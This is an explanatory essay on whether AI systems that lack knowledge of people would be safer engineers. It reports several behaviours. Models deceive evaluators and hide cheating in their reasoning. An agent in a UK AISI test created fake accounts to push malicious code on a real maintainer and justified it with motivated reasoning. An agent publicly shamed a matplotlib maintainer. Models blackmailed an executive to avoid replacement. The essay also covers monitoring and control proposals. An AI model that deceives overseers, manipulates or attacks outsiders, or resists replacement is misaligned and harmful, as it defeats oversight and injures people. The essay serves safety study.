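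To do this, the model only had to link certain details about a user to certain replies. The background information usually included hints that the susceptible users were gullible, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed those hints. A people-free scientist could form a similar link if every design it submitted carried the inspector's name. From its scores alone, it might learn that one inspector approves reports with many diagrams and another approves short ones, which would be a small model of human behavior.

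The misbehaviour was hard to detect and hard to remove. After training in which 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. When Williams and colleagues had a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model in the booking experiment stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began to discourage users from booking at all.

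Language models played the users in these experiments, so the results don't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Critics writing in ICLR Blogposts, who doubted Wen and colleagues' results, accept that training on user feedback has led models to mislead people in commercial systems, but they distinguish this from training on paid scorers' judgements. Williams and colleagues explain that a model usually has no information about the paid scorer who will judge a particular output, so it can learn only tricks that work on scorers in general. An inspector who works with the same AI every week is more like a user, because the AI could learn what works on that person. Developers could reduce this risk by removing inspectors' names and changing who checks which design.

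The hidden booking error also shows that people often see only part of what an AI has done. Lang and colleagues proved that feedback based on such a partial view can teach an AI to make its work look better than it is. Leaving things out isn't always misleading, though. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) proved that even an AI that shares a person's goals may sometimes do best by withholding information, for instance when the person makes more mistakes with all of it. An inspector may prefer ten clear pages to ten thousand complete ones, but the AI can choose the right ten only if it knows something about what she needs.

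General models can go beyond stumbling on tricks and begin to work out what their scorer rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents claiming that the program scoring the model rewarded finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained another on documents claiming the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise.

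The first copy of a version from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, and the second did so 9 per cent of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A model that had only picked up habits that earn high scores would behave much the same whatever it believed about its scorer, so the larger gap late in training suggests that the model had come to rely more on its beliefs about what the scorer rewarded. The scorer was a program, so the experiment doesn't show that o3 had learned more about people. But a general model already knows a lot about people, and it could apply the same strategy to a human inspector.

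### What should the feedback score?

When a machine checks the results, very little information about people enters training. Human inspectors can then provide an independent audit, as long as developers don't keep adjusting the AI until the inspectors are satisfied.

A machine check can still share people's blind spots. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the correlation between the two-test score and a judge's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two judges. A model that learned to pass those two tests was therefore also learning to pass a typical human check. A full set of tests would have caught many of the faulty programs. An AI can also exploit errors in a physics simulator by finding a bracket that is strong only in the simulation. A laboratory test of a real steel bracket would be a good independent audit, because it doesn't rely on the simulator's approximation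 of physics.

Having people score results is useful when nobody can write down what makes a design good, but it rewards designs that look good. Each score contains fairly little information about the scorer. The 900 choices used to train the robot to do a backflip contain at most 900 bits, about as much as a 150-word email, since English text carries roughly one bit per letter.

Process feedback also scores how the system reached its result, so it can catch an engineer's mistakes when two of them happen to cancel out. But a scorer may reveal more about herself in two pages of comments than in all 900 choices. Shah guesses that for physics, process feedback increases the information a system gets about people tenfold, while for sales it hardly increases it at all. If that is roughly right, the choice of feedback matters most for the systems that developers would most like to keep ignorant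 of people.

Process feedback can also teach a model to hide its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its score. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the scorer could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. The first run made the model's reasoning look more honest, and it could have done this without teaching the model anything about the people who might read it.

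Google DeepMind's MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a form of process feedback meant to prevent tricks that take several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action with the highest total of:

reward now + expected rewards later

MONA replaces the second part:

reward now + the overseer's approval of the action

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be before seeing what happens. In the camera game, ordinary training gives the agent credit for blocking the camera because doing so leads to an extra point later. Under MONA, that later point doesn't count, and an overseer who sees no good reason to block the camera won't approve of it.

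Farquhar and colleagues also tried this with language models. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA got lower scores on its own tests, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided whether to approve them. The researchers had invented data in which nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. MONA prevented this, but the model did it again when the overseer's approval of a summary depended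 on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The overseer therefore has to judge beforehand whether an action seems sensible, not go by the score it led to.

MONA has two drawbacks for training a superhuman engineer. It can't prevent a trick that works in a single step, so a report that immediately misleads the overseer still earns approval. It also discourages good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance, and a superhuman engineer's best designs might look just as strange.

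A less capable overseer may reduce the agent's performance even more. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compares the original results from the camera game with new ones in which the overseer had to learn what to approve from examples. In the original results, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time with ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 per cent of the time. With the best learned overseer, the agent didn't cheat either, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath's agent may not have had enough practice, because it trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

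## When do technical agents turn to manipulating people?

An AI that learns from inspectors' scores may mislead them out of habit. An agent can also plan to manipulate a particular person because they are in the way of its task. In July 2026, an agent working on a cybersecurity exercise did this to a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise.

### Four conditions

A system will manipulate someone in the course of technical work only if roughly four things are true:

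- it has a goal that a person stands in the way of;
- it knows enough about people to find a way of influencing that person;
- it has a channel to reach them, such as email or a comment page;
- nothing restrains it sufficiently, whether its training, its instructions or controls outside the system.

How much an AI needs to know about people to manipulate them depends on the method. An AI that invents a supporter for its own proposal needs to know little more than that people care what others seem to think. It would need to know far more to win over a suspicious inspector who has worked with it for years.

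Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent knows enough about people to manipulate them and finds someone in its way in one task out of 20. It can reach that person half the time, and when it can, its restraint fails one time in 100. It will then attempt manipulation in 1/20 × 1/2 × 1/100 of its tasks, or one in 4,000. A company that gives such agents 100,000 tasks a day would see about 25 attempts a day. Halving any of these three rates would halve the attempts, and removing the agents' means of reaching people would stop the attempts.

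A formal solver does not meet the first three conditions. Ferrari and Sigmund's program searches for a stiffer bracket design, and the problem it solves includes no people who could object.

A people-free scientist might meet the first condition. If its goal is to get a bridge built, an inspector who rejects the design is in its way. But it would start with very little knowledge of people, and its reports might be its only way to influence them. It would have to learn something about the inspector before it could plan how to manipulate her.

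A general model has the knowledge to manipulate people and can reach anyone who reads its answers. But it often has no goal that manipulation would serve. Changing a user's mind, for example, doesn't help it check a beam calculation. An instruction can supply such a goal, as when Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to get people to take one side of an argument.

A technical agent can easily meet the first three conditions together, because long tasks often involve people who review code, own accounts or grant permission. Whether the agent then manipulates those people depends on the fourth condition, restraint.

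### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it challenged seven models to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. To measure what the models could do, AISI connected them to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the 122 runs described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten, out of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

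In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods, which failed. It found that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and searched for a project the machine might be downloading software from. It submitted malicious code to one such project, whose developers had no link to the test, apparently so that the machine would download the code and give Mythos 5 access.

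A project maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, first had to approve the code. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press for approval. An outside developer then examined the code and warned that it was malicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 replied from a fake account to make the changes look safe. Mythos 5 called the problems a reviewer had found an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct them while trying to put the malicious code back. It told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," as quoted in Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026).

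Nobody approved the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

AISI never told the model to deceive anyone. It also didn't tell the model to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't realised that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, faulty instructions also barred the model from the network it needed for the intended solution, which made the challenge nearly impossible. These faults can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model had not acted as its developers intended.

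### What changed the model's behaviour?

AISI then replayed the incident in a simulation, where the model could do no harm (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During a long task, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real. In one set of tests they let the model continue its task, and in another they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

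With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet even with all 16, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25 runs.

Information about the maintainer changed only what Mythos 5 said, but a direct prohibition changed its behaviour in most runs. The prohibition still failed in three of 25 runs, which is a lot for a safeguard, and with so few runs the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Timing also seems to matter. XenoSpectrum reports that models attacked less often when they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

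The model's explanations help show why the information had so little effect. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often cited a file in the project, containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, as a sign that the whole project was bait. Many real programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. Mythos 5 also argued that a proper exercise would never depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise, but this assumes that the attack itself was part of the exercise.

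Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning". They suspected that training had rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks, but they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

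In some attacks, the model gave no such excuse and did not consider the harm in its written reasoning. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model.

### How other models behaved

AISI also replayed the incident with other models. In its main comparison, six of seven models frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. The contradiction between the models' answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

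Järviniemi and colleagues also invented 100 other cybersecurity challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason it gave for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
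| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Delivering malicious code isn't itself manipulation, and some attempts to deliver it didn't involve influencing a reviewer. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 per cent of its runs but tried to influence a human reviewer in only about 6 per cent, perhaps because most of its runs reached a length limit before finishing.

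GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no practical way to carry out an attack. In terms of the four conditions, Opus 5.5 seems to have had restraint, while GPT-5.5 may only have lacked a channel. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse if someone gave it a working email account.

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be true, and a test that the newer models don't recognise would tell them apart.

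Results also vary widely between tests. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 per cent of AISI's runs. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* cites an Anthropic assessment in which the same model took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for its predecessor. The two tests used different situations and counted different actions, so neither figure is the model's general rate of misbehaviour.

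UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more unauthorised attack activity from GPT-6 Astra than from the two earlier OpenAI models. But in 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it is hard to know what it would have done on the real internet.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent in ordinary use applied a different kind of pressure. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change meant to speed up matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a human to be responsible for contributions. The agent looked into his past work and published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice against AI, and suggested that he was insecure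 and protecting his own position. It later published an apology.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said the agent was an experiment in contributing to scientific software and worked with very little supervision. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, but had given the agent a personality description that encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down. An anonymous account is weak evidence about who decided what. If it is accurate, nobody asked for an attack on Shambaugh, but the operator's instructions made one more likely.

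The first three conditions clearly held. Shambaugh stood between the agent and its goal, the agent could find and interpret information about him, and it had a blog. It is less clear that the post was an attempt to get the code accepted. It may have been closer to retaliation, written in the style of the many angry posts programmers have published about each other. Either way, public shaming can pressure a maintainer, and the next maintainer may be more reluctant to say no.

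### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic had already seen models threaten people in experiments it published in 2025. In the best-known one, a model managed email for an invented company. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the plan, and in one version of the experiment Claude Opus 4 did so nearly every time.

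The researchers designed the scenario to give the model a secret it could use and few other ways to protect itself or its goal. The experiments therefore showed that models could choose blackmail, but provided very little evidence of how often they would do so in real use.

Anthropic later reported that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, no longer blackmailed anyone in this test. But Mythos 5, released eight months after Haiku 4.5, still put pressure on a real maintainer. Good behaviour in a famous scenario evidently didn't carry over to a long technical task with a different kind of obstacle.

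### Could the circumstances explain it?

Sceptics can point out that the AISI test was unusual. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* notes that the testers had asked the models to hack and had turned off the safeguards against hacking. Deceiving people is a standard hacking technique, so a model playing a hacker has a reason to think of it that an agent designing a bridge lacks. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about how far their results apply outside cybersecurity challenges.

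This is a good reason not to apply the figure of nine runs in 43 to engineering in general. But the maintainer was a real person who had not agreed to take part, and the exercise did not permit the model to attack them. Engineers also face obstacles of this kind. A bridge agent might find that only an inspector is keeping it from finishing on time, and it could reach her more easily than Mythos 5 could reach the maintainer.

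The model may also have thought that it was attacking a fictional character. AISI said in August that it couldn't be certain what the agent understood about its situation. The replays make an honest mistake less likely, since Mythos 5 continued even when its summary described the maintainer as real. They don't rule it out, because a model's answer to a question may differ from whatever guides it during a task. For safety, the difference may not matter much, because a developer can't rely on a restraint that disappears whenever the model convinces itself that nobody is real.

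Another possibility is that the models were imitating human writing. Their training data includes accounts of hackers who use false names, programmers who quarrel in public and fictional computers that fight being switched off. The blackmail scenario in particular reads like a story in which blackmail comes next. Imitation would explain where a model's methods came from, but it wouldn't make them harmless. Mythos 5 also went beyond repeating a familiar plot, since it answered particular objections and changed its story when a reviewer found a fault.

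The imitation theory, if it is right, also counts against the idea that engineering produces manipulation. All of these systems were general models that had learned about people from human text before anyone gave them a technical task. Their behaviour shows that such a task can prompt a model to use social knowledge it already has. To show that technical skill creates that knowledge, researchers would need a system that learned engineering without human text and then began to manipulate people, and nobody has reported one.

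Technical skill may still make an AI a more dangerous manipulator, even if it understands people no better, by letting it reach more of them. When Mythos 5 failed to attack in AISI's simulations, it had often failed at something mundane, such as getting an email address or opening an account. A more capable engineer gets past more of these obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attacks became more frequent from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to the OpenAI models that followed.

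## Would an engineer that does not understand people be safer?

Mythos 5 pressured a maintainer by using knowledge of people that it had before its task began. An engineering AI without that knowledge would find it much harder to do the same. But keeping an AI ignorant of people also removes some ways of supervising it, and it could still design something dangerous.

### Why leave people out?

A programming mistake can do more harm if the AI knows a lot about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that a system with an accurate model of people is only a small change away from one that uses the model to manipulate them. Suppose engineers have 100 reports on sound bridge designs and use an AI to predict which one an inspector would approve, so that they can find the clearest. If a programmer forgets to exclude unsound designs, the same AI may pick the report most likely to get a bad bridge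 approved. A similar mistake in a program that models only steel would give a wrong answer about steel, but the program would not be choosing answers for their effect on the inspector.

Kumar and Garrabrant also imagined a bug that reverses an AI's goal. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, while an AI meant to satisfy people's preferences would work against those preferences. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019 while training its language model GPT-2 on people's preferences. A bug reversed the scores. People had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write it whatever the prompt.

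Outsiders could also exploit an AI that cares about people by threatening to harm someone. A criminal might threaten to hurt hostages unless the AI hands over a design. That threat would have no effect on an AI that cared only about circuits.

These arguments concern the worst outcomes, which Kumar and Garrabrant thought human models would make more likely. They didn't consider the case against human models decisive, but they concluded that developers should decide early whether to model humans, because it should be done either very well or not at all.

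By 2021, Garrabrant thought the best reason to keep an AI from modeling people was that this would make it easier to monitor. Suppose developers can partly see what an AI is thinking about. If it is supposed to work only on physics, they can treat any sign that it is thinking about people as a warning. If it is allowed to model people for honest purposes, they also have to work out why it is doing so. For example, an AI that expects an inspector to misread a diagram may be about to correct the diagram or take advantage of her mistake.

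Garrabrant guessed that after 20 years of hard work, researchers might be able to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing honest modelling from attempted manipulation. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, but agreed that it becomes harder as an AI's task gets closer to manipulation.

Later experiments give Garrabrant some support. Rathi and Radford's classifier was better at recognising a broad subject than at making finer distinctions within it. But Sahin and colleagues found that a language model handles outdated beliefs much as it handles outdated records. An alarm meant to detect reasoning about false beliefs might therefore go off whenever an engineering AI compared an old drawing of a bridge with the bridge after repairs.

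Garrabrant was also unsure about reasoning about agents in general. An AI that designs defences against hackers has to consider what an attacker would do next, even if it knows nothing about human attackers in particular. A listener pointed out that such an AI could attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human. Garrabrant thought this kind of reasoning was less dangerous than reasoning about people, but worried that a very powerful AI might be impossible without it.

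### What would developers give up?

Process feedback teaches an AI about people, so developers who want to keep it ignorant of them have to give up much of this oversight. Shah thought that was a serious loss. An AI trained only on results might reach correct answers by strange reasoning that nobody had checked. Garrabrant accepted that this risk was real but wouldn't say whether it was greater than the risk of manipulation, and he wanted researchers to work on both.

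The comparison may depend on how capable the AI is. For systems far smarter than people, Shah found the kind that doesn't understand people much more frightening. Developers who supervise an AI's reasoning can hope that it has learned to try to help, which would still protect people after it came to understand them. If an AI is safe only because it doesn't understand people, that safety ends once it learns to. Garrabrant also didn't want anyone to rely on such a system forever.

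Shah had also argued that ignorance makes an AI less useful. An AI could behave in a huge number of ways, and to pick out the right one, developers need information about what people want. Each bit of information halves the possibilities. In an example with invented numbers, if there are about a million possible behaviours and people would be happy with only one, developers need 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A general rule such as "avoid large side effects" might supply three bits, which would leave about 131,000 possibilities. An AI that could work out the other 17 bits for itself would be very useful, but it would have to understand people well.

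This objection matters less for a wing than for a bus network. Shah expected that developers could give up the most useful systems only if one group had a very large lead or countries cooperated closely. He considered plans that rely on human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant wasn't satisfied with any plan, so he wanted researchers to try several. Even Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

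Hubinger worried that the inventions of a successful AI scientist of this kind might make it much easier for other people to build powerful AI, without helping them make that AI safe. He suggested using the AI scientist to develop technology that might help, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer). Garrabrant had a similar idea. Another participant in the 2021 discussion imagined copying AI safety researchers and letting them work for a simulated century in five minutes.

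An emulated researcher would be an extremely detailed model of a human, so this plan would only postpone the problem, though the delay might be worthwhile if the researchers used it well. General models can also help with safety research, so an AI scientist that doesn't understand people wouldn't have to do that work. But if general models are in use anyway, they could still manipulate people, so keeping one engineering system ignorant of people removes only part of the risk.

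### Harms that need no human model

An AI doesn't need to understand people to harm them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI with the goal of reducing deadly diseases, which might decide to eliminate all life because then nobody could be ill. Less extreme accidents are more likely. An AI that designs a dam might flood a cemetery because the specification didn't mention it, much as Shah's robot sometimes broke a vase that nobody had told it to avoid. Not understanding people raises the risk of these accidents, since an AI that knew what cemeteries mean to people could ask before flooding one.

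Some designs are dangerous even when they do exactly what the user wanted. An AI that can design medicines could probably also design poisons. Developers could forbid it to work on certain chemicals, but if it didn't understand people, it would judge users' intentions poorly. It might answer a question about how gas spreads through a ventilation system without noticing that the same user had just asked about poisons and crowded buildings.

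Users can also supply the understanding of people that an engineering AI lacks. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. An engineering AI could write such software from a description of the test and the engine. It wouldn't need to know why anyone wanted the software, because the people planning the deception would already have worked out what inspectors check.

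Even an AI with no knowledge of psychology might come into conflict with people if it had goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares an AI trained on rewards to a bear that does tricks for fish. A strong enough bear can take the fish without doing the tricks, and a capable AI might likewise take control of the computer memory that stores its rewards. As the paper points out, the AI wouldn't need to understand the human mind deeply to realise that its operators might object. It would then have a reason to hide what it was doing or to stop them from switching it off, and it might find a purely technical way to do either.

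### What do current proposals restrict?

Developers can try to prevent manipulation by limiting an AI's knowledge of people, its goals or its autonomy, for instance by requiring a person to approve every message it sends. Most current proposals do not limit its knowledge of people.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a system that would have limited goals but would still understand people, including what can harm them. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop the idea, describes how the system would work. Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true.

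The predictor learns from human text but treats it as evidence of what people say. If a contractor writes that a bridge is safe, the predictor records that the contractor made this claim and infers possible reasons for it. The contractor may have tested the bridge, or may want to be paid. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. If it forecasts that the bridge will collapse and the city closes the bridge, the closure does not affect the predictor's reward. Separate code, which people can inspect, carries out any actions, and a safety check withholds answers that seem too risky.

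Bengio's team proved that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate many separate answers to mislead people. Training wouldn't encourage this coordination, and it would penalise the inaccurate probabilities needed for the deception.

A predictor could help someone manipulate people even if all its answers were honest and accurate. Someone could ask it how likely an inspector is to approve a design after reading each of 1,000 letters, then send the one most likely to win approval. The safety check might block these questions, but LawZero acknowledges that its proof doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that similar mathematics could provide guarantees for an agent too. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin,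 notes that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes a way to limit what an AI knows about people. A safe general predictor would write training data on a carefully chosen subject for a narrow AI, which could then become superhuman at chemistry, for example, without becoming an expert in persuasion or hacking. The generated data might make it easier to train the narrow AI without human text. But if the narrow systems were agents with goals, they could work together, and an engineering AI might get help from one that understood people.

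"Tool AI" proposals mainly limit autonomy and breadth. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, opposes building AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. A system with only one of these properties worries him least, and a system with two needs careful management. A superhuman engineer would be very capable and fairly general, so his approach would mostly restrict its autonomy. If it did act alone, its developers would have to state the probability of a failure and justify that estimate. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also argued for tool AI in a speech.

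These proposals would allow a tool to know a lot about people, and Aguirre says personalised persuasion and manipulation would remain a significant threat. Limits on autonomy may also be hard to maintain. *From AGI to ASI* describes strong economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight, and predicts that the most influential systems will be fully autonomous agents.

Limits on computing would restrict engineering systems whether or not they understood people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

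6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text, this gives 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Those models would need approval. An AI scientist trained with 50 times as much computing would be illegal, even if its training text contained nothing about people. Smaller systems could continue, including narrow ones for engineering.

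Recent bills define the AI they would ban by what it can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed in the US Congress, would ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A program that designs only brackets wouldn't meet this definition. An AI scientist that doesn't understand people might, because science and engineering include a broad range of tasks. The ban would also cover AI that someone could easily modify to reach this level, which might include an AI scientist that could learn about people quickly.

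The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A superhuman engineer that was poor at everything involving people might not meet this definition. In Britain, a bill introduced in September 2026 would prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors, according to MLex (2026). Bills like this one, which come from individual members of parliament rather than the government, very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

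### Do rules on manipulation cover engineering AI?

The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban can apply to engineering software as well as to chatbots. The ban would be hard to apply, though, to a system that had merely picked up a habit of writing misleading reports, because the law refers to "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques.

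The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models who sign it agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including manipulation of large populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions, which might include a bridge inspector. The code wouldn't cover a formal solver, because a solver isn't a general-purpose model. An AI scientist that does not understand people might count as general-purpose if regulators considered science and engineering broad enough.

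Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework calls for extra precautions if a model becomes good enough at manipulation that someone could misuse it to cause severe harm. Tests of Google's general models would also benefit engineering agents built on them. But tests in which a model talks to volunteers about investments or supplements could miss how an agent treats a maintainer who won't accept its code.

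In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It decided to address persuasion through rules on how its models behave and how customers use them, including limits on political campaigning. Those rules can apply to an engineering agent built on an OpenAI model. The framework still tracks cybersecurity, so OpenAI might catch an agent like the one in the AISI incident for its hacking ability, whether or not it was good at persuasion.

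A persuasion test could also miss a people-free scientist that does very badly in conversation but has learned from inspectors' scores to write reports that hide a bridge's faults.
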